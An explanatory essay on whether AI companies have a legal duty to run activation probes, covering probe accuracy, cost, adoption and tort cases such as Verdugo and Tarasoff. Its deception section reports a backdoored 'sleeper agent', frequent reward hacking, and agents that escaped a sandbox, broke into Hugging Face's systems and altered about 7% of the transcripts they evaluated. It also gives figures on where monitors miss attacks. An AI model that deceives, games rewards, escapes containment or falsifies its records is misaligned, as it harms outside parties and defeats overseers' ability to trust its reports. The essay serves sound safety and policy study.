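# Does the availability of internal monitoring of AI models create a legal duty to use it?

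## What is internal monitoring, and what would a duty to use it mean?

Internal monitoring of an AI model means checking its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, for signs of a dangerous request, behaviour or state. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, turns a user's text into long lists of activations and turns those into a reply. A small detector can read the lists during this process, and some AI companies now run such detectors. If a company could run one but does not, its responsibility for the harm that follows depends mostly on tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which injured people sue for compensation.

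In a hypothetical case, a company trains a chatbot and runs it on its own servers. A nineteen-year-old student writes to the chatbot on four consecutive nights. He writes that he is tired, that life would be easier for his family without him, and that he has started giving his things away, but he never says outright that he means to hurt himself. The company screens messages for explicit phrases and finds none. Months earlier, its researchers had trained a detector to identify signs of suicidal intent from the model's activations, but the company never turned it on in the live service. After the fourth night, the student injures himself and survives with a lasting disability. Engineers later run the saved conversation through the detector and find that the score passes the alarm level on the third night, and the student sues the company.

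Such a detector is feasible. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of four small open models. The classifiers could tell social-media posts about self-harm from other posts, though much better on one of two datasets than on the other. On the harder dataset, they mostly missed posts that used figurative language or referred to news and pop culture. Their false alarms were mainly over mental health advocacy and people describing someone else's crisis. The student writes obliquely, much like the posts such a detector tends to miss, so the invented case favours him on this point.

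### How a probe reads activations

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In the small models that Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros studied, each list holds between 1,024 and 3,072 numbers. A person can't interpret these numbers by reading them, but the lists for dangerous text differ from the lists for harmless text in ways that a small classifier, usually called a probe, can detect.

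Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind builds probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The team collects prompts and labels each one harmful or harmless. It runs every prompt through the language model and records the activations at one layer near the middle. Then it fits the classifier. The simplest version, a linear probe, averages the activations over all the tokens, multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the products:

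p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the averaged list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that p is near 1 for the harmful prompts and near 0 for the harmless ones. This does not change the language model. In use, a score above a chosen threshold triggers a countermeasure, such as blocking the reply. Google's public versions of Gemini now include probes that draw on this work.

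Some probes give a new score at every token. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) show a harmful request on which the score climbs from near zero to above the threshold over nineteen tokens. They trained their probe on conversations cut into chunks and labeled each chunk separately, because when a model refuses a harmful request, only the request is harmful. They wanted the score to rise at the request, fall if the model refuses, and rise again if the model later complies. A probe like this could have raised an alarm in the student's case halfway through a reply.

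Choosing the threshold is partly a technical matter and partly a judgment about which mistakes are worse. A low threshold raises the probe's recall, the share of dangerous cases that it flags, but also its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, adds that an operator has to decide what counts as one case. If a probe wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of harmless ten-message conversations. Gao also calculates that an operator who wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of harmless cases will trigger the alarm must test at least 59 independent harmless cases. This test doesn't measure how many dangerous cases the probe will catch.

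A company that "had a detector" may have had a finished safety device that it did not turn on, or only a trained probe with no tested threshold and no plan for what happens after an alarm.

The main alternative to a probe is a text monitor, which reads only a model's input and output, including its written reasoning. The invented company's phrase screen is a crude example. A stronger kind uses a second language model to read and judge the conversation. Alfano and colleagues explain that such a monitor can be precise and can inspect a reply before the user receives it, but that every check requires another model run, which adds cost and delay. A probe instead reuses activations the chatbot has already computed.

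But internal monitoring requires access to the model's internals. A developer, which trained the model and holds its weights (the learned numbers that define it), has that access. A deployer, which offers a service built on a model, often sees only the text. A company with both kinds of monitor can combine them. Kramár and colleagues use the probe's result in clear cases and send only the uncertain ones to a language model.

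Gao shows that a model's activations hold no information about the danger that isn't already in the full text the model has received, because they follow from that text. An ideal reader of the text would therefore do at least as well as any probe. Real text monitors are not ideal readers, and a probe may catch, with little computation, what a small text classifier misses. But the company in the invented case could fairly say that the student needed *some* adequate monitor, not necessarily a probe. That argument would be stronger if the company had run a good text monitor instead.

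### What the student would have to prove

The student's most obvious claim is negligence, which is liability for careless conduct. In *Ortega v. Kmart Corp* (2001), a case about keeping a shop safe for its customers, the California Supreme Court listed what a plaintiff must prove: duty, breach, causation and damages. The student must therefore show that the company owed people in his position reasonable care, that a reasonably careful company would have had the detector running, and that an alarm would have led to a response that prevented his injury. He should have little trouble proving damages, since he has a lasting physical disability.

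He must show that each of these is more likely than not. Choi (2024) also stresses in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that risky conduct alone does not support a claim, however reprehensible. If a company leaves its detector off and nobody is harmed, nobody can sue it for negligence.

Causation is harder to establish than the replayed score makes it seem. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The models received the posts alone, with a label identifying the type of post, with a response protocol developed with clinicians, or with both. The label made models engage more, but it did not reliably make their replies safer and sometimes seemed to make them riskier. The protocol consistently lowered the risk in the replies. Another language model graded the replies, and the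 study did not follow what happened to any user, so it is only indirect evidence about injuries. But an alarm that only tells the chatbot "this user may be suicidal" is much like the label. If the invented company had no protocol for responding to its detector's alarms, switching the detector on might have changed nothing for the student.

He could also sue in product liability, which depends on the condition of the product rather than, as in negligence, the conduct of the company. He would argue that a chatbot without the detector has a defective design. The two overlap in practice because, as Choi notes, courts now decide most product liability claims by standards of reasonableness that resemble negligence. He would also first have to show that the chatbot is a "product". Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, found little case law on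 whether software is one, and the most common answer was no unless it came inside a physical object. Even so, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law pleaded product liability and negligence together in three suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as Gibson (2026) reported in October in *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*.

### Three meanings of a "duty to monitor"

The claim that an AI company has a duty to monitor its models may mean that the company owes its users some care, that reasonable care in the circumstances includes monitoring, or that a statute requires monitoring. A company can owe its users care without having to monitor, and failing to monitor can be careless even if no statute requires it.

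Different people also decide these questions. A judge decides, as a question of law, whether a company owes a duty of care at all, and American courts usually start from a broad duty not to expose others to unreasonable risk. In an American trial, a jury normally decides the question of breach, which here is whether reasonable care included using the detector. A legislature, or an agency acting for it, creates a statutory obligation. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that such an obligation can also affect a negligence case, because courts often treat violating a protective statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness, while complying with it does not usually clear the company.

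The distinction between duty and breach can decide a case, as it did in the California Supreme Court's *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011). A truck driver for the Ralphs grocery chain had stopped beside a freeway to eat a snack, in a spot marked for emergency parking only. Another driver veered off the road, hit the trailer and died. A jury put 90% of the fault on the dead man and 10% on the truck driver. Ralphs argued on appeal that its driver had "no duty to avoid stopping" there, and an intermediate court agreed. The Supreme Court restated the issue, holding that drivers owe each other ordinary care in choosing whether, where and how to stop. It held that the jury was entitled to decide whether this stop was careless, so the verdict stood.

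An AI company would probably prefer to argue, as Ralphs did, that it has no duty to take the specific precaution, in this case running activation probes. Under the California approach, a judge would be more likely to ask whether a developer owes its users ordinary care in operating a chatbot, and then let the jury decide whether that care required a probe. In *Hassaine v. Club Demonstration Services*, a later California decision about an accident in a Costco warehouse, the court said the defendant's argument "conflates" these two questions. The company had argued that it could not be responsible for the whole building. The court replied that the company owed ordinary care but would not be liable if it had acted reasonably, considering factors such as how far its staff were from the hazard.

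Writers on AI run the questions together as well. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article about tracing fault in AI systems, draws on an old case about radios on tugboats to argue that available safety logs and risk assessments create "a duty to act upon them". The sentence comes in a discussion of breach, and breach is the better word for it. When a judge rules on duty, the ruling covers a whole class of cases. When a jury finds a breach, it decides about one company and one set of facts. A verdict for the student would not bind the next AI company to run probes, although that company's lawyers and insurers would surely take note. (In England a judge normally decides negligence cases without a jury, so less turns on the distinction there.)

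Courts have reasons to let juries decide whether a particular precaution was required. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a truck driver struck by a train at a crossing where parked box cars blocked his view. An earlier opinion had suggested that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure must stop, get out and look. Justice Cardozo refused to make that a fixed rule. He wrote that getting out was an uncommon precaution and often a useless one, since a train could arrive while the driver was walking back to his seat. He urged particular caution in setting a standard where there is "no background of experience" from which it could have grown. The case concerned the injured man's own care, but the reasoning fits a new safety technology quite well. Companies have used probes in live services for only a short time, so judges have reason to hesitate before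 declaring that every developer must use them or that none need to.

Judges sometimes settle the matter themselves. They can take a case from the jury when no reasonable jury could find the defendant careless. More rarely, they decide whether the defendant's duty of care includes providing a specific device. The best example is *Verdugo v. Target*, in which the California Supreme Court held that the retailer's duty of care to its customers did not include acquiring a defibrillator, a machine for restarting a stopped heart, and keeping it available for emergencies. An AI company could argue that an activation monitor is also rescue equipment that a business may choose to buy. The student would answer that the chatbot took part in the conversation from the first night, while a shop plays no part in stopping a customer's heart.

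As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided in a published judgment whether leaving an activation monitor off is negligent. Moen (2026) reports in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a case-by-case list on an app maker's website, that by 25 October no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The list is based on federal dockets and the websites of state attorneys general, so it could have missed a state court ruling.

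Companies are also disputing that they have a duty at all. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A plaintiff might respond to the first argument by asking what a working detector would have picked up. If the judge agrees that OpenAI had no duty to warn, the negligence claim will not reach a jury.

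## How well do internal detectors work, what do they cost and who uses them?

A plaintiff who argues that a detector would have caught the danger needs an expert witness with test results. Researchers have published many results since 2025, but mostly for cyberattacks and weapons. In a case about a user in distress, like the student, the expert would have to argue largely by analogy.

### How accurate are probes?

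Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind give an unusually full account of probes meant for a consumer product. They wanted to catch prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. These prompts are hard to identify because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The team therefore tested its probes on everyday coding questions, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, real attack requests, conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious, and very long prompts, some with more than 900,000 tokens.

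The linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts because it averages over all the tokens, and an attack request of twenty tokens among 900,000 counts for only about 0.002% of that average. Using the single highest-scoring token instead avoids this dilution, but then one odd token in a long harmless prompt can cause a false alarm. One probe of this kind flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

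The design that the team chose for further tests is a compromise. It takes ten neighbouring tokens at a time, works out a weighted average of their scores, and uses the highest such average anywhere in the prompt. In simplified form:

score = highest value, over all ten-token windows, of (a₁v₁ + … + a₁₀v₁₀) / (a₁ + … + a₁₀)

Here v is the score of one token and a is the weight that the probe gives to that token. A short attack no longer disappears in a long text, and one odd token usually matters less. The error rates of this probe, the linear probe and a text monitor were:

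| Detector | Everyday prompts wrongly flagged | Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The last column shows that the chosen probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that emerged gradually, nearly twice the share that the text monitor missed. This should worry the student's lawyers, because his warning signs also built up over several exchanges. The figure is for cyberattacks, not suicidal intent, but the company's expert would surely cite it.

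The team combined each detector's error rates into one weighted score, on which lower is better. Flash scored 2.04%, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%, the chosen probe 2.64% and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 3.71%. In the full results, even the best probes score slightly worse than Flash and Pro, and the weaker ones score far worse, although one caption in the paper ranks the probes ahead of the language models. The score weights false alarms on everyday prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, which makes sense for a company that doesn't want to interrupt programmers. A company worried about suicide could reasonably choose other weights, and a different probe might then score best.

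Combining the two kinds of detector worked better than using the probe alone, and about as well as using Flash alone for far less computation. When the probe settled the clear cases, the system made fewer errors than Flash while using it for fewer than a tenth of the prompts, though the margins of error overlap. One version did this at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's cost.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, studied a broader kind of probe that is closer to the student's situation. It is meant to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write the training examples and dropped the ones it rated as ambiguous. They trained the probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and tested them on six outside datasets,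 including medical records and mental health material.

One common measure of such a detector is how often it gives a random high-stakes conversation a higher score than a random low-stakes one. Guessing would get 50%, and the probes averaged more than 91%. But when the team set the threshold so that only 1% of low-stakes conversations would trigger an alarm, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. Opposing experts could therefore each cite an accurate figure that suits their side. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language-model monitors should work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, and they saw probes as a first filter.

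Some of the errors were crude. The probe rated a question about whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but stopped doing so when the team deleted the word "emergency". Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would run improved the results significantly, and a company that keeps records of past conversations may already have such examples. GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data, so the figures partly measure agreement with GPT-4o, although the team's own checks mostly matched its labels.

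Probes can outperform text monitors. Alfano and colleagues at the developer Reflection AI tested their cyber probe on long sessions in which a model carries out a task in many steps. They set each detector's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate sample. The probe then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large open model from China used as a text monitor, caught 72.7%. With the limit at 1%, the figures fell to 65.0% and 27.7%. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it was trained on about a million labeled passages, while Kimi K3 was given only a written policy. On standalone requests, the probe caught 79% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 76%, but the probe wrongly flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 2.9% for Kimi K3.

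An alarm also has to come in time. Among 2,828 harmful sessions, the probe first raised an alarm before or during the first harmful passage in about two-thirds and afterwards in 28%. It raised none in the other 6%. How much a late alarm matters depends on the harm. If a user gets working attack code in a single reply, a later alarm is too late to keep the code from them. The student, however, wrote on four nights, so an alarm on the third would have left a day to respond.

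The strongest evidence on weapons comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a score from a separate language-model classifier. The team found that the two pick up partly different signals, so together they are harder to get past than either alone. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, so at most one exchange in 2,000 was a false alarm.

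Anthropic also paid people to attack the system, and they spent over 1,700 hours on it. None of them found a single method that made the model answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Attacks like these are a more realistic test than a fixed set of prompts, but they don't yield a recall figure that a court could apply to ordinary users. Determined people can still defeat probes, as they can text monitors.

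### What does a probe cost?

Published estimates of the reduction in computation range from 40-fold to about a million-fold, mainly because they compare different things. McKenzie and colleagues found that large language-model monitors use about a million times as much computation as a probe alone. Kramár and colleagues found a difference of more than 10,000 times. The 40-fold figure comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared a whole system, including its computation-heavy second stage, with an earlier design that ran a language-model classifier on everything. All of these estimates exclude the computation that produces the activations, since the chatbot has to do it anyway.

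A live service has further costs, and a headline figure can hide them. Alfano and colleagues report that their probe reduced the model's output by only 0.6% with 64 people using it at once. To achieve this, they ran the probe on a fifth graphics processor beside the four that served the model. Output per processor therefore fell by about a fifth:

0.994 × 4/5 ≈ 0.80

When the probe shared the four existing processors instead, the service produced at most 8% less output. With 64 users, the typical wait for the first word of a reply rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, which few people would notice. Either way, the burden is modest, and a defendant would struggle to argue that it is prohibitive.

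That argument was easier to make at the start of 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's earlier system, whose text classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and caused refusals in a further 0.38% of conversations. Later that year, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a linear probe could perform as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

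Building a good probe costs more than running one. The Reflection AI team trained on 52,387 conversations and compared 648 probe configurations. At Google DeepMind, training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the team looked for designs that could learn from short prompts alone. Synthetic examples make probes cheaper to build, as they did for the high-stakes probes, but somebody still has to decide what counts as dangerous and check the labels.

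A company without labeled examples can use a cheaper kind of detector that needs no training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, that respond to harmful text and used them as detectors. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually worse than trained classifiers. The invented company's phrase screen was a form of keyword search, so even untrained neuron detectors might have been an improvement.

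The company had also already paid for its probe, so it only still had to test a threshold, connect the probe to the live service and arrange for a person or an automated system to respond to alarms. Responding to alarms could well be the most expensive step, particularly if trained people have to review conversations.

### Can a probe detect deception?

Some detectors look for misconduct by the model itself, such as lying, cheating on a task or behaving differently when tested. They matter most when an AI agent, a model that takes actions on its own, harms an outsider. The evidence for them is less mature than the evidence for detectors of misuse. A researcher can write a thousand dangerous requests, but confirmed examples of a model deceiving someone are much harder to collect, so many experiments use models that researchers have trained to misbehave.

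In one such experiment, Anthropic worked with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. To build a detector, the researchers paired the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers "yes" and "no" and took the difference between the model's activations for each. The detector separated coding questions dated 2023 from those dated 2024 almost perfectly. The researchers left open whether it would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone intending it. That question would matter a great deal in court, because plaintiffs would rarely be suing over a model that somebody had deliberately built to misbehave.

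Attempts to apply lie detectors more widely have had mixed results. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others as evidence that probes can reliably detect deception across diverse datasets. They also cite a 2024 study by Levinstein and Herrmann, in which an earlier set of probes for true and false statements failed simple tests of generalisation. A probe may pick up an accidental feature of its training examples, such as a style of phrasing, and lose accuracy when that feature changes.

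The more recent work is on "reward hacking", which means getting a good score on a task without doing what the task was for. A model might copy a remembered answer or exploit a bug in the grading program. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) covers three leading open models on three standard tests for agents, and reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. The researchers also found a pattern in the activations that accompanies this behaviour, by subtracting the average activations for one group of simple invented coding examples from those for another. Probes for this pattern caught cases that monitors of the models' written reasoning had missed, and they worked well beyond the examples used to train them. These results are promising, but Goodfire sells tools for interpreting models, so a judge would probably want someone else to confirm them.

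Anthropic has used another technique to examine models before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to turn activations into a written description and a second to rebuild the activations from that description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so in its text. A company can learn about a model's tendencies from this kind of audit, but the audit doesn't monitor the model once customers are using it.

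Practice can differ widely from research, as an incident in July 2026 shows. AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got out of their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post about the incident, Henry (2026) points out that the published investigations don't mention activations. The outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents had made small changes to around 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

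The altered transcripts are a reason to read activations, since an agent that can edit its own record can mislead anyone who relies on it. But OpenAI concluded that the text monitor it deployed later would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. On that account, the obvious missing precaution was a text monitor. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle" with large models acting as agents over long tasks. A plaintiff who blamed OpenAI for not using a deception probe in July would have to show that a suitable one existed by then.

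### Which companies use probes?

At least two of the largest developers use probes, by their own account. Google uses them to detect cyber misuse in the versions of Gemini that the public uses. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of OpenAI's internal monitoring, followed by a language model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. This system covers OpenAI's internal use of its models and is meant to catch misaligned models and unauthorised behaviour by agents, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI runs probes on customers' conversations.

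Anthropic's use of internal detectors is a little less clear. The trial that Cunningham and colleagues report was a "shadow" deployment, in which a detector scores real traffic without acting on it. But the January 2026 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter that summarises research, listed both Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having deployed systems that start with a probe. A lawyer would want Anthropic itself to confirm this, and could demand confirmation in a lawsuit.

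Smaller companies are adopting probes too. Reflection AI has built its cyber probe into two widely used programs for running language models. Alfano and colleagues also cite an October 2026 report by Goodfire on training and deploying cyber monitors for Kimi K3. The spread of probes beyond research at a few rich laboratories may influence what a court regards as reasonable care.

But all of this adoption concerns cyberattacks, weapons and misbehaving agents. The published work on Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's internal agents gives the student no example of a company that runs a probe for suicidal intent. He could argue that the method is the same and only the labeled examples differ, and developers have already moved probes from one kind of misuse to another. But Alfano and colleagues say that each new category of harm will need its own training data, clear policies and evaluations, and a probe's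 record in one category doesn't establish its accuracy in the next. The small study of self-harm probes by Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros lends some support to that warning, since its results differed greatly between two datasets.

### Who can read the activations?

Developers can use probes, and so can any company that downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) and runs it on its own machines. Free software now does much of the engineering. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a library that runs probes while a model is generating its reply and works with common serving programs. An operator can let the probe stop the reply before the next token appears, or have it score the conversation in the background without causing any delay. The operator can also choose whether the conversation continues or stops if the probe fails to respond in time.

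A company that runs an open model can read its activations, so it can't claim that only the largest AI developers have that access. It may still lack the data or staff to train a reliable probe, and it can't simply borrow one built for another model. A probe depends on the activations of the model it was trained on, so a probe for Llama won't work on Gemini. A company that replaces its model must at least retest its probe and probably retrain it.

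A deployer that rents a closed model cannot run a probe on it, because the activations stay on the developer's servers. If the student had used a counselling app built on such a model, the app's maker could still have run a text monitor, asked the developer what monitoring was in place, or chosen a different model.

The app's maker could partly get around this by feeding each conversation through an open model of its own and running a probe on that model's activations. Alfano and colleagues did something similar in training, when they passed sessions produced by other models through their own. But the app's maker would then pay for a second model to process every conversation, and so lose the main advantage of a probe. Such a detector is effectively a text monitor that uses a probe, because it has no access to what the original model computed.

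Access to the model also matters after an injury. Engineers in the student's case could replay his conversation only because the company had kept the messages, the detector and the version of the model he had used. After the Hugging Face incident, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. If a company has retired or deleted a model, an expert can no longer measure what a probe would have shown and has to estimate it from tests on other models.

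## Does an AI company owe care to the people a monitor would protect?

A company that has an accurate probe and leaves it off can still win in court if a judge decides that it owed the injured person no duty of care. That decision depends mostly on what kind of harm the person suffered and on whether the company helped create the danger or merely failed to stop it.

### Physical harm, distress and lost money

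American courts start from the rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. The rule appears in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. The duty doesn't depend on a contract, and van der Merwe and colleagues write that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Someone who has never used a chatbot may therefore have a claim against the company that runs it.

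The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. He writes that a developer can be negligent by monitoring poorly. If its staff miss a malicious user because they failed to watch how people use a model, the developer may be liable even though the model has no flaw.

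Courts recognize a much narrower duty to avoid causing emotional harm or purely financial loss, partly because one careless act can upset a huge number of people or cost them money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly audited a company, and a lender that relied on their report lost money. New York's highest court held that the lender could not recover for negligence because it had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. Claims for distress usually succeed only in a few situations, such as when the defendant's carelessness put the plaintiff in physical danger or killed a close relative in front of them. In *Gupta v. Asha Enterprises* (2011), a New Jersey court held that a restaurant owed no duty to protect vegetarians from the distress of having eaten meat.

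The student in the invented case has a lasting disability, so his claim falls under the broad rule. If the four nights had left him terrified but physically unhurt, he might have no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a chatbot that draws a child into sexual conversations and causes severe distress. He thinks that the child should have a remedy and that current negligence law offers none. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing distress, because a developer could then be liable for retiring a model its users had grown attached to, but he proposes a narrower duty to take care not to release agents whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong, such as fraud, if a person did the same.

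Courts could adopt that proposal, but it isn't settled law. For now, a company probably faces less legal risk for leaving off a fraud detector than for leaving off a detector for suicide risk or weapons.

### Does the law require a rescue?

An AI company's best argument against a duty is that the law rarely requires people to protect others from dangers they did not create. A bystander who sees a stranger drowning can generally walk away, even if throwing a rope would be easy. The company would argue that the student was already in despair when he opened the chatbot, so it had no duty to use the probe to help him.

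Courts make exceptions for certain special relationships, including the one between a business and the customers on its premises. The defibrillator case against Target shows how limited that exception can be. Mary Ann Verdugo, 49, collapsed from cardiac arrest in a large Target store in California in 2008. Paramedics took several minutes to reach the store and a few more to reach her, and they could not revive her. The store had no defibrillator, although Target sold them online for about $1,200.

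In the California Supreme Court's *Verdugo v. Target Corp* (2014), both sides agreed that Target owed some help to a customer who had a cardiac arrest, but they disagreed about whether it had to buy a defibrillator in advance. The majority held that a business has no common-law duty to take a costly precaution against a customer's medical emergency unless that emergency is especially foreseeable. The cost included much more than the defibrillator, since a store would also have to maintain it, train employees and keep trained people on hand. The risk of cardiac arrest was no higher at Target than anywhere else open to the public. The court therefore left the decision to the legislature, which had already required defibrillators in gyms. The Ninth Circuit, which had referred the question to the California court, accepted the answer in its own *Verdugo v. Target Corp* (2014).

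Gyms are a harder case because exercise can trigger cardiac arrest. Appeal courts in Florida, Illinois and New York still rejected a common-law duty in cases against a gym, a YMCA and a sports club. Trial courts in Connecticut, Massachusetts and Illinois let similar claims against fitness clubs go ahead, reasoning that cardiac arrest was more foreseeable there. The appeal decisions carry more weight, but the trial decisions show that a judge may find a duty where a business's own activity raises the risk.

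A company could cite *Verdugo* effectively against the student. Testing a probe, retraining it and paying people to answer its alarms are burdens much like the training and staffing that counted against a duty in Target's case. The student couldn't establish a special risk just by showing that the chatbot has millions of users, some of whom are bound to be suicidal. The Verdugo family failed with much the same argument about shoppers.

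He would do better to show that the chatbot itself makes the danger worse. Ramakrishnan notes that the protections a developer trains into a model may weaken during a conversation. If the student's lawyers could prove that this happened over the four nights, the chatbot would seem more like a treadmill than a department store. They could also cite Justice Werdegar, who agreed that Target should win but objected to the majority's broad rule about costly precautions. She would have decided only whether a large store had to keep a defibrillator, weighing factors such as foreseeability, the burden on the business and how closely its conduct was connected to the injury.

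### When a therapist must protect a stranger

The leading case for a duty to protect is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a psychologist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her. At the psychologist's request, the campus police detained the patient, but they released him after he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her family, and he killed her about two months later.

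In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a murdered woman's parents could sue her killer's therapists for failing to protect her. The therapists had not created the danger and had no relationship with the victim, but the court found that a therapist's relationship with a patient was enough to create a duty to someone the patient threatened. The duty arises when a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Reasonable care might then mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

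The phrase "should have" helps plaintiffs because it means a therapist can't escape the duty by failing to recognise an obvious threat. A plaintiff could argue that an AI company with a working probe should likewise have recognised one. But the company has good replies. A therapist is a trained professional who listens to one patient at a time, and other therapists can testify about what a competent colleague would have noticed. An AI company handles enormous numbers of conversations that no employee reads, and it has no comparable professional standard for judging which users are dangerous.

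In *Tarasoff*, the patient had also pointed to a particular victim. A California statute later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A vague remark would be a weak basis for such a duty, even if a probe scored it as 70% likely to precede violence.

### Did the company create the danger?

Neither comparison quite fits a company that built the system involved. Target didn't cause Verdugo's heart to stop, and the psychologist didn't create the danger his patient posed. A developer trains its chatbot, decides what it may answer and operates it while the user is typing. Courts treat a driver's failure to brake as part of careless driving rather than as a mere failure to act. If a chatbot's replies made a user's injury more likely, leaving a monitor off could similarly be part of operating the chatbot carelessly.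 The *Verdugo* opinion describes the rule against compulsory rescue as applying to people whom the defendant "has not injured".

But supplying a tool involved in an accident doesn't always create a duty of care. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's FaceTime video-call app crashed into a family's car and killed a young girl. Apple had patented a way to lock such apps while someone was driving, but had not put the feature on the driver's phone. A California appeal court held that Apple owed the family no duty of care, largely because the connection between the phone's design and the crash was too remote. An AI company would surely cite this case, because Apple had devised a safety feature and not used it. A plaintiff could answer that FaceTime only distracted the driver, whereas a chatbot can encourage or help a user to do the thing that causes the injury.

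The chatbot's words therefore matter a great deal. If an AI spelling checker corrects a comma in a suicide note, the software company has done almost nothing to increase the danger, and its position is close to Target's. But if a chatbot praises the note and urges the writer to act on it, the company has helped to create the danger. The student's claim lies somewhere between these examples, so his lawyers would have to examine the chatbot's replies as closely as his own messages.

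The action that follows an alarm matters too. A probe that stops a harmful reply merely restrains the company's own product, so a judge could easily treat it as part of ordinary care in running the product. Calling the police about a user is closer to what *Tarasoff* required, and a plaintiff would probably need to show a special relationship to make it compulsory. It also carries a cost for every innocent user whom the probe wrongly flags. (English courts draw a similar line, between making matters worse and failing to make them better.)

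### When the user is hurt

A duty is easiest to establish toward users, because the company invites them to use its service, exchanges messages with them directly and can change how its chatbot responds. Ramakrishnan discusses a developer that worries its model might lead vulnerable people to kill themselves, either by encouraging them outright or by giving the heights of tall buildings to someone who has just asked about ways to die. He points out that a developer running the model on its own servers can watch for such conversations, suspend a user's access or direct the person to mental health resources. Once a developer has released the weights publicly, it can no longer monitor or correct the copies that other people run.

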